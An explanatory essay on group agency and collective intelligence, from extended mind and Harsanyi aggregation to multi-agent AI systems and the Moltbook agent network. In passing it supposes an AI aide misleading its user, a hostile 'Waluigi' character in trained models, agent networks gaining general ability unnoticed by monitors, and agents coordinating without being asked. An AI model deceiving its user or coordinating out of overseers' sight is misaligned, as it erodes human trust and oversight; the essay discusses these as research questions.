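The *extended mind* thesis is easy to confuse with the idea of a group mind, because both place part of the mind outside the head. Clark and Chalmers proposed it in 1998 with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and she remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. For the notebook to play this role, it must always be at hand and easy to use, and Otto must trust it without checking.

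Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that using something constantly doesn't make it part of one's mind. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's mind has only grown to include his notebook, and the story still contains just two minds, his and Inga's. Nor does the thesis imply that consciousness extends beyond the head, since Clark himself thinks it stays there.

In Schneider's argument about the global brain, a person becomes part of a larger system, rather than a device becoming part of a person's mind. A phone could be part of its owner's mind even if no global brain existed, and a global brain could include people whose own minds did not extend beyond their skulls.

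Married couples often remember things for each other. If one spouse knows the birthdays and the other knows the passwords, each may be something like the other's notebook, and their minds may overlap without forming a third mind. To be an agent in its own right, the couple would need beliefs and aims that belonged to it as a couple. It might come close if both spouses agreed on a budget and kept to it in a month when each privately wanted to spend more.

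A group agent can rely on written records much as Otto relies on his notebook. A court's records of past cases, for example, guide its rulings long after the judges who wrote them have retired. But if Otto replaced his notebook with an AI agent that had its own aims, that agent might have reasons to mislead him, and the two of them would be closer to a small committee than to one extended person. Whether such a pair counts as a single agent is a question for formal theories of nested agency.

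## How can one reason about minds made of other minds?

The usual theory of rational choice works well for Otto alone or for an AI notebook with its own aims, but it has trouble with the two as a pair. In that theory, an agent has a fixed boundary and a single set of preferences. The agent gives each outcome a number, called a *utility*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This suits a gambler deciding on a bet, though he may be torn between the thrill and his debts, and he may be playing for a syndicate. Firms likewise contain departments with their own plans and belong to industries that lobby as one.

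People who overlook these levels tend to make two mistakes. They may attribute the whole's aims to its parts, and assume that everyone in a hospital's billing office is trying to cure patients. Or they may attribute the parts' aims to the whole, and assume that a swarm of AI agents is safe because each agent is. List and Pettit's imaginary company illustrates the danger of the second mistake, because it gives up a pay rise against the judgement of every employee.

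### Mindless parts and far-reaching goals

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that an explanation of the mind has to end in parts that have no mind. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986), which Ananthaswamy (2026) discusses in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, describes a mind as a society of simple processes. When a child stacks blocks, a process Minsky called Builder switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it on top. Builder itself does little more than this switching, but together the processes can build a tower. Another process, Wrecker, works to knock the tower down. If the two conflict for too long, the process above them, which drives the child to play, loses out to a rival such as hunger.

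Minsky's theory explains how a child can want two things at once without having a complete mind for each want. But he described many mechanisms and gave no general mathematics for how parts form a whole. Ananthaswamy reports that researchers from Canada and Germany recently supplied some for a special case. They showed that simple agents such as bees, interacting by simple rules, are mathematically equivalent to one large agent dealing with many environments in parallel. Employees don't follow simple rules, so the result doesn't apply to a firm.

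The biologist Michael Levin allows the parts of a mind to be minds themselves. He ranks agents by their *cognitive light cone*, the largest region of space and time that their goals cover. A bacterium pursues sugar over a tiny distance and a few minutes. A dog's goals reach further, and a person can work for something on another continent that will happen after her death. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells grow a new one and stop when it has the right shape, a goal far larger than any cell. Levin thinks that cells achieve this by sharing electrical and chemical signals, and that a cancer cell has disconnected from this network and returned to goals the size of a single cell. In 2013, he and Brook Chernet reduced the number of tumour-like growths in tadpoles by changing the voltage across cell membranes.

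*Notes on Compositional Agency* reads Levin as saying that a system with some degree of intelligence consists of parts with slightly less, with no sharp cutoff at any level. On this view, one need not decide exactly where agency starts. But it doesn't explain how the goals of the cells combine into the goal of a leg, which is what one would most like to know. The size of a system's cognitive light cone, meaning how far its concerns reach in space and time, is also a poor guide to its influence. A man who worries about the death of the Sun has a larger cone than a central bank that plans two years ahead, but less influence.

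### Adding up what the members want

For one kind of group, the economist John Harsanyi worked out in 1955 exactly how the goals must combine. Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does so too, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever all the members are indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent as well. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant:

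U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Harsanyi derived the adding of members' utilities from the fact that an even gamble between two prizes is worth the average of the two. The group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities, and weighted sums are the only formulas that preserve such averages. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, no member needs a negative weight.

The result fails when members hold different beliefs. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated this with two men who want to fight a duel. Suppose each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each believes he has an 85 percent chance of winning, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, and both want to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to −4. A group that weights them equally and maximises the sum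 will forbid a duel that all its members want. Philippe Mongin had proved in 1995 that the problem is general. Roughly, when members' beliefs and utilities both differ enough, a group with a single set of beliefs and utilities can always respect unanimous preferences only by adopting one member's beliefs and utilities.

Another solution is to let the weights change. In 2017, Andrew Critch considered a machine that serves two owners with different beliefs, under a policy that can't be changed without making it look worse to at least one of them. He showed that the machine has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the machine then observes. Money moves between traders in a prediction market by the same rule. The machine may be sensible, but it doesn't have one fixed set of preferences, because its priorities depend on whose forecasts come true.

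### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, wants a theory that treats such groups as the normal case. In 2025 he sketched a *scale-free* theory of agency, which applies the same rules to the drives in a person, the people in a firm and the firms in an economy. Its agents are coalitions whose members bargain with each other and need a reason to do so honestly. If a coalition simply maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, they have a reason to lie. For example, if a firm gives its spare money to whichever department says it needs it most, every department will exaggerate.

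A fair coalition may also want things that no sum of utilities can capture. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised the case of a benefit that only one of two people can have. For example, a mother with one ticket and two equally eager children may well prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket directly to either child, but all three choices have the same value in Harsanyi's sum.

Ngo presented his sketch as half-formed, and it doesn't settle how the members should bargain. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) works out one small part of such a theory. They model an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, on the view that an agent predicts, and so in effect favours, whatever it aims to bring about. An outcome's utility to an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They use this quantity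 because developers train language models to maximise it. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1 across outcomes. They then examine whether joining can leave every member better off, as judged by that member's own utilities.

It can, as a small example shows. Take two drives in one person, with equal weights. Both strongly favour staying at home, but one leans a little towards the cinema and the other towards the pub. For the cinema, the product is 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016, whose square root is 0.04, and the pub gets the same. Staying at home gets 0.90. These add up to 0.98, and dividing by 0.98 gives the third row:

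| | Home | Cinema | Pub | Expected utility to each drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drive alone | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Second drive alone | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Combined by multiplying | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |
| Combined by averaging | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |

Multiplying helps both drives because it moves weight from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they share. Averaging leaves both worse off because it is like picking one drive at random to decide alone, which hurts the other when they disagree. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help one member without hurting another.

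With only two outcomes, even multiplying the members' probabilities can't benefit everyone, because the combined probability lies between their own. If two members favour different outcomes, both lose, and if they favour the same one, the member that favours it more strongly loses. With three or more outcomes, every member of some groups can gain, but in other groups no choice of weights benefits everyone. An agent that gains by joining a group may also contain subagents that don't, so a department may welcome a merger that doesn't benefit some of its staff.

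The paper applies the same mathematics to the worry that training a language model to play a friendly character ("Luigi") also brings out its hostile opposite ("Waluigi"). In the paper's model, drawing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces misbehaviour more than only reinforcing the friendly one. This is a theorem about small changes to probabilities, so it offers little direct guidance on how to train a chatbot.

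The model's weak point is that it treats prediction and desire as the same thing. Someone who is 90 percent sure of rain may be hoping for sun, but in this model he favours rain. Both drives in the example gained because the combination was more certain of something they already favoured. Still, the model gives an exact result about when parts would agree to form a whole, and this field has few exact results.

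### Both levels as agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit says a full theory should use the same kind of mathematical object for a company and its employees, whereas much of economics treats workers as agents and the firm as a set of contracts between them. The theory should also let the levels hold different beliefs and have goals concerning each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict but nobody had the mathematics to connect their cases.

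For now, Kulveit treats a collection of agents as an agent if doing so helps to predict its behavior, a test he takes from Dennett. A reader of his post proposed a more formal test, which counts a choice as intended if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Suppose both players decide by tossing their coins. Each has a good reason to do this if he believes that his opponent would exploit any predictable choice. But the pair's joint result is a random mixture of four outcomes, and a mixture is never better than the best outcome in it. No utility could therefore make the mixture the pair's single best choice, so the pair doesn't intend it, even though each player intends to toss his own coin.

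That is an example of aims that exist in the parts but not in the whole. But the test is too lenient in other cases. Two players who each simply show heads count as having a joint intention, even if they have never met. The reader called the model extremely simplistic, and it would need at least some condition about how the players affect each other. Progress may be slow because so few people work on this. *Aligning what?* puts the research effort around Ngo, Kulveit and several others at the equivalent of five to ten full-time people.

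### Which level does the causing?

A theory that allows agents at several levels needs a way to decide which level to use. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed choosing the one where causes are most informative about their effects. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), he calls this a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

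His measure is *effective information*. One puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and asks how many bits the starting state gives about the next one:

effective information = uncertainty about the next state − uncertainty that remains once the starting state is known

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a system with four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always leads to itself. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, which gives an uncertainty of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Three quarters of the time, the system starts in one of the first three states, and knowing which one still leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The effective information is therefore 2 − ¾ × 1.585 = 0.81 bits.

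We can group the first three states as A and call the fourth B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the system starts in A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the starting state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. The cruder description has more effective information than the four-state one, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*. He compares it to sending a message over a noisy line, where more information can get through if the sender uses fewer signals that won't be confused with each other.

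The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was not persuaded. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls the gain a matter of normalisation, because "equally often" means different things at the two levels. If all four states are equally common, then the system starts in A three quarters of the time, not half. Here is what each description gives when both use the same starting frequencies (with the three states in A equally common):

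| Share of starts in A | Share of starts in B | All four states | Grouped into A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions score the same in both rows. Hoel gets his gain by comparing the 0.81 in the first row with the 1 in the second. As Aaronson points out, someone who knows the exact state can always work out which group it belongs to, so the exact state can't predict less than the group does.

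Hoel defends the even frequencies by comparing them to a randomised trial. The Intrinsic Perspective's *A Primer on Causal Emergence* explains that a fair test of a light switch tries "on" and "off" equally often, so that people's habits with the switch don't affect the result. This is a good reason to use even frequencies at any one level, but it doesn't explain why one may change them when comparing two levels. Hoel also suggests that nature may drive some systems evenly at the higher level, but then one should use those frequencies for the detailed description too.

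Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges criticism of the even frequencies. The new version credits several levels at once, each for what it adds to how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. A thermostat shows why one might want this. The room's temperature had to be what it was for the thermostat to read 20°C, but the exact positions of the molecules did not, because countless other arrangements would have given the same reading. The calculations still treat all states at a given level as equally likely, however. On one of the new measures, the four-state system scores 0.41 in detail and 1 when grouped, so the objection to the old comparison can also be raised here.

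A more modest but still useful idea survives the objection. In the table, the grouped description loses nothing, because knowing which of the three states the system is in doesn't help to predict whether it will stay in A. The equation for a swarm of bees also groups, counting how many bees support each site and ignoring which ones they are. Other groupings do lose something. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which combines two kinds with different effects on the heart, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind one raises. "What the company wants" may often be a quantity like that. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) requires of a usable grouping that the groups alone be enough to predict what happens at the group level, and that each group be a good enough substitute for the states it summarises.

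The same group of minds can fit more than one description. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the hypothetical example of a firm run entirely by AI agents, which one could describe as a market, a predictive system or a single utility maximiser. The firm may be aligned with human aims under one description and misaligned under another, so an inspector who checks that the agents trade honestly with each other learns little about how the firm as a whole treats its customers.

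### Where one agent stops

All these methods start from a list of the system's parts, so somebody has to decide what belongs on it. One popular proposal uses *Markov blankets*, which Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. A blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so once one knows the blanket's state, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. In Pearl's networks, the smallest blanket around a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

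The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators treat such blankets as the boundaries of living things. A cell's membrane lets the outside affect the inside through some channels and the inside affect the outside through others. Friston's group compares the first kind of channel to senses and the second to actions. Blankets can also lie inside larger blankets, so the same definition could cover cells, bodies and societies, as a theory of nested minds requires.

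Real boundaries leak, however. If a firm dealt with its customers only through a call centre and one had a record of every call, further facts about the customers would reveal nothing more about head office. But head office staff also read the news, marry customers and buy the firm's products. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* describes a program that looks for blankets in simulations of simple agents. When agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program soon merged them into one. Members of any working group interact, so a strict test for blankets would tend to find the group and miss its members. A looser test needs a threshold, which the mathematics doesn't provide.

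Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a deeper criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Pearl's blankets belong to a model, and choosing different variables gives different blankets. They argue that treating a blanket as a physical boundary in the world needs extra assumptions, which the mathematics alone can't justify. *A Macro Agent and Its Actions* also treats borders as necessary for agents, but uses integrated information theory to give a quantitative account of causation. For large groups, this brings back the problem that there are too many ways to divide the parts to check them all.

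### Do the whole's interests count too?

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that a community is a fictitious body whose interest is the sum of its members' interests. If he was right, counting the community's interest alongside theirs would be double counting. For example, if a flood reduces the welfare of each of a hundred villagers by 10 units, the total loss is 1,000 units, and adding another 1,000 for the village would count every villager's loss twice.

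Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle whether he was right, because it assumes a list of members and doesn't determine who should be on it. A group doesn't belong on the list just because it is an agent. A firm may aim to survive, but if it feels nothing, its bankruptcy may be bad only for the people it employed, supplied and served. List and Pettit took a similar view in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that the rights of group agents should depend on what serves individual people.

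If a group can have experiences of its own, however, its suffering would add to its members' suffering, and leaving it out would undercount the total. It would still be unclear how much weight to give the group's suffering. If the United States counted as one more person, its interests would hardly ever matter against those of 300 million citizens. If it counted in proportion to its size, its interests could outweigh theirs, and a government might claim to be sacrificing citizens for the good of a being that only the government could speak for.

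The same question arises inside a person. Kulveit hopes for a formalism that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He observes that some people run a kind of internal dictatorship, suppressing many of their motives, and says that he tries to get his own desires to cooperate. If each desire had a vote, a person with many conflicting desires would count for more than someone content, so few would conclude that desires deserve votes.

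In the mathematics of Lee and colleagues, replacing a member with two identical copies and splitting its weight between them leaves the combined agent unchanged. This rule is sensible for a committee, because members gain no advantage by bringing duplicates of themselves. It is less obviously right for welfare. If a mind can suffer, two copies of it in separate pain may well be twice as bad as one, and halving their weights would then hide half of the harm.

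## Can many AI agents together do more than the best one alone?

Companies run many copies of one AI model at the same time because they expect the copies to get more done together. Some researchers think that AGI or superintelligence will first appear in a group of AI systems rather than in a single model.

### General intelligence in pieces

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term *patchwork AGI* for general intelligence that could arise from many specialised AI agents working together. Their example is a financial report. One agent divides up the job. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth writes code to look for trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

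The argument that many agents together could do more than the best one alone is partly economic. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper ones that do a specific job well enough. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let these agents find tools and pass work to each other. A better *orchestrator*, the program that assigns work to the agents, could then suddenly raise the ability of the whole network without a new model.

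Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice at first if a network of agents became generally intelligent. Developers can run a standard set of tests on a single model, but there may be no clear point at which a network becomes general. They propose watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. A network that includes people could still count in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

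The paper is partly out of date. It puts most models' limit on software tasks below three hours of human work, but METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, put the limit for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The more one model can do, the less other models are needed to fill its gaps. In December 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* that the Google DeepMind researchers see no convincing evidence of a patchwork AGI yet, and accept that AGI may arrive as a single model.

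Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy that his records helped to run. But this history is a weaker guide to AI, because developers can enlarge a model, whereas people couldn't enlarge their own brains and had little choice but to organise.

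Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also expect, in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, that AGI may come through societies of agents. According to Neely's *Agent networks* (2026), they think the intelligence of these societies lies in the rules, procedures and precedents of the software around the models, and that well-orchestrated agents can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model.

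*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein et al., 2026) offers a thought experiment about superintelligence. Suppose that AI models stop improving on the day they reach AGI, when there is enough computing power to run 1,000 copies. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, there will be enough for 100 million copies five years later. Whether that population would amount to superintelligence depends on how much each extra copy adds. The paper grants that early experiments show gains on only some tasks, and that larger groups lose more to coordination problems.

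### An argument inside one model

A single model may already work a little like a group. *Reasoning models* write out their working before they answer, and the working often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind. Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, studied this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). They gave more than 8,000 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models. Another language model then marked each question-and-answer exchange, shift of perspective, conflict between views and reconciliation it found in the working. These appeared much more often in the reasoning models' working, even after the researchers accounted for its greater length.

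That was only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. In a smaller reasoning model, they found a pattern of activity that accompanied expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", in conversation. They then strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent.

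In another experiment, they trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it for correct answers but not for conversation. Its conversational habits still increased. A model first trained on dialogues also learned faster than one first trained on monologues.

The gain in accuracy is large, but it doesn't show that the model contains a "society". Surprise may simply make a model stop, notice a mistake and try another combination, which helps in Countdown. People also check their own work this way, saying "no, that's 74" while doing a sum, without imagining a second person. Evans and colleagues write that conversation causally accounts for the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks, but the steering experiment supports only the narrower claim that one conversational habit helps one model at one game. If a model can argue usefully with itself, a company also has less reason to pay for two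 models.

### The same budget for everyone

Anthropic's research system, made up of a lead agent and subagents, beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's own test. But the comparison wasn't equal, because Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as much. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the amount of text an agent processed explained 80 percent of the variation in its results. A single agent might therefore have done much better if it had been allowed to process as much text as the team.

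Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared one agent with four kinds of team, using models from three developers and 180 combinations of model, team and task. Everyone had the same tools and the same total budget of text. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a program pooled their answers. "Centralised" teams had a manager, "decentralised" teams talked among themselves, and "hybrid" teams did both. These are the average scores, where 1 would be perfect:

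| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 (centralised) | +81% |
| Finding facts on the web | 0.318 | 0.347 (decentralised) | +9% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664 (decentralised) | +6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 (hybrid) | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In Minecraft, a player has to turn logs into planks and planks into sticks before making a pickaxe, so each step changes what is available for the next. Agents who share such a job have to keep telling each other what they have done, which uses up part of their budget for thinking. The independent team did worst in Minecraft, scoring 0.170, 70 percent below the lone agent.

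The researchers also found that teams rarely help once a single agent scores above about 45 percent. This is only a rough rule, because their statistical model explains only about half of the variation and the office tasks in the table are an exception. On those tasks, the single agent scored 63 percent and the best team still did slightly better.

Information theory gives a reason to expect lone agents to do well. If one agent reads a document and sends a summary to another, the summary can't contain more information about the document than the document itself, and it usually contains less. A lone agent that can use everything it has read avoids this loss. A team has the advantage when there is too much material for one agent to handle at once, or when speed matters. Five agents searching at the same time may finish much sooner than one, even if they use as much computing power in total.

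### A million moves without a mistake

Voting is another way to use many agents, and it worked very well in one case. Cognizant's *Beyond big models* describes how the company's researchers used voting among more than a million tiny agents to solve a 20-disc version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system completed it without an error.

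Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Each agent sees only the current position and proposes one move. For every move, the system keeps asking until one proposal is ahead of the others by a fixed number of votes. Suppose that the required lead is three, that each agent is right with probability p, and that all the wrong agents propose the same wrong move. Then the system chooses correctly with probability

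1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³)

Without voting, an agent that errs on 0.2 percent of moves would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Voting cuts the chance of a mistake to about 8 in a billion per move, which leaves less than a 1 percent chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle.

This result is easy to overrate, because the agents already had a correct strategy in their instructions and only had to carry it out. A short computer program can solve the same puzzle. As with Condorcet's juries, voting also makes results worse when the voters are usually wrong. If agents get a move right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers the system's chance of getting it right to 23 percent. The method needs a problem that someone can divide into steps that are all easy.

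### Copies share their mistakes

The same formula treats the votes as independent, but copies of one model were trained on the same text, so they often make the same errors. Developers usually add some randomness to a model's choice of words, and voting removes the errors that come from this randomness but not those that come from training. If the errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies would be equivalent to about two independent judges.

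Combining different models tends to help less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options and errors are spread evenly across the three wrong ones, that should happen a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

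Discussion does not remove a shared mistake either. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li tested AI agents that debate a question over several rounds. They found that a simple majority vote accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to the debate. In their mathematical model, an agent is as likely to move another agent away from the right answer as towards it, so each agent's expected accuracy stays the same from round to round. To improve, the group needs something that favours correct answers, such as a calculator or a program that runs code.

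The 100 million copies in Genewein and colleagues' thought experiment would therefore be most useful where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose that each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability 0.001, and that software can recognise a valid proof, so one success is enough. A thousand attempts then have a 63 percent chance of producing a proof, and five thousand have a 99 percent chance. But if no copy can come up with the required idea, even 100 million attempts won't find the proof. On questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a new law will work, the copies' agreement would be little better evidence than the opinion of one copy.

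### When do agents complement each other?

A group can also gain when its members do different things, but copies of the same agent tend to react alike. Christoph Riedl, who led the pooled study of *c* in human groups, examined this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). In the experiment, ten agents each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

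Suppose ten agents each name a number, and the numbers must add up to 53. If every agent names 5, the total is 50, which is too low, so they all go up to 6. The total is then 60, which is too high, so they all go back to 5. Agents who all react in the same way can repeat this forever. The group would reach 53 if three agents went up to 6 and the other seven stayed at 5.

Riedl measured *synergy*, the information that agents provide together about what happens next, beyond what each provides alone. Suppose that two agents each show 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and that the group's next result is 1 exactly when the two numbers differ. Either number alone reveals nothing about the result, but both together determine it:

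synergy = 1 bit from the pair − 0 bits from the first agent − 0 bits from the second = 1 bit

He also ran the calculation on shuffled records, to see how much apparent synergy would arise without any coordination.

Groups given plain instructions showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the agents settled into stable differences. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, those differences began to complement each other in ways that suited the goal. Changing the instructions was enough to make a set of similar agents more like a team. But a group can have synergy and still miss its target, and Riedl concludes that good performance needs shared aims as well as different contributions.

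Theory suggests that such differences should matter most when agents share resources. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models agents that share a list of tasks, a codebase or limited computing power. They get in each other's way when they do the same thing, as when two programmers rewrite the same file. Complementary roles, such as coder and reviewer, then bring gains that no agent could achieve alone. In the model, agents can maintain these roles through their own signals, without an orchestrator to assign them.

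### Conventions that nobody chose

Sometimes agents have to become more alike. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether agents can do this without a leader. In each round, two agents from a population each picked a name from a short list, and both earned points if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a population. After enough rounds, nearly all the agents used the same name.

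The populations also had preferences that their members lacked. An agent with no memory of earlier rounds might choose evenly between the names, yet some names won far more often than others. This can happen if agents that have just failed to match are slightly more likely to try A than B, because more agents then meet A, remember it and use it next time. The bias doesn't show up in tests of a fresh agent, so companies that test their agents one at a time could miss it.

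The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Enough of these agents could overturn the convention, and the share needed ranged from a few percent of the population to more than half, depending on the model and the name.

These experiments are good evidence that AI agents can coordinate without a plan, but they don't test whether a group can do more than its best agent alone. One name was as good as another, so there was no right answer to find. The same process could lead a population to agree on a false belief if its members were rewarded for agreeing.

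### What happened on Moltbook?

A much larger experiment began in January 2026, when the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. Within days, the agents seemed to be founding religions and complaining about their owners, and many observers took this for the start of an AI society.

The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 each. David Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed the first three and a half days, in which 6,159 active agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Of these comments, 93.5 percent received no reply. About a third of all messages were exact copies of a few popular texts. The network of who replied to whom looked much like a human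 one, with a few very active members and short paths between strangers, but the agents hardly conversed.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to find out how much of the activity came from people. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for new posts. An agent that posts at regular intervals is therefore probably acting by itself, while irregular posts suggest that its owner is telling it when to write. Li classed about 15 percent of the active agents as autonomous and 55 percent as under human influence, and left the rest undecided. None of the six most famous episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

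Timing is indirect evidence, because an agent may also post irregularly when its software crashes. But when Moltbook came back after almost two days offline, agents with irregular timing returned first, as one would expect if their owners were reconnecting them by hand. Even an agent that posts at perfectly regular times may be playing a character that its owner wrote.

Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou (2026) looked for signs that the agents influenced one another. They report in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that individual agents hardly changed how they wrote in response to others, and that no agent gained lasting influence. *Superminds Test* (2026) gave problems to the whole network. Moltbook had over two million agents by then, but it did no better than a single leading model on hard reasoning problems and rarely combined pieces of information that different agents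 held.

Moltbook is a poor test of the best that agents can do together, because almost none of the agents there had a shared task. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in a July evaluation had coordinated without being asked.

### Towards a science of agent societies

Evans and colleagues point out that social scientists have spent a century studying how size, hierarchy, roles and conflict affect human teams, and that AI developers have used almost none of this research. They propose building institutions for AI agents, because they think large groups of agents will need roles and rules similar to those of a courtroom. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Neely accepts this argument for the quality of the work but not for responsibility, and wants a named person to answer for each system as a whole.

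Tomašev and colleagues want to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and to look for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. Tracking the hardest tasks would be more informative if researchers also tested each group's best member alone with the whole group's budget. Otherwise, a group could seem more intelligent just because it used more resources.

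AI agents also allow an experiment that researchers can't do with countries. A researcher can start a thousand societies with identical members, change one rule in half of them, and see which half does better. Because the members are the same in both halves, differences in their ability can't explain the result. But if every member is a copy of one model, the result may not hold for other models.

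## What does AI do to the collective intelligence of people?

Most people ask one chatbot, rather than a society of AI agents, to help with a letter or a broken program, and much of the help they get originally came from other people. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who asks for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

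"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" compares the models with print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out, and with markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise that information. Like the price of tin in Hayek's example, a language model condenses a vast amount of information and loses much of the detail, but unlike a price, it can also turn the result into a summary, a poem or a letter. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, describes the models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

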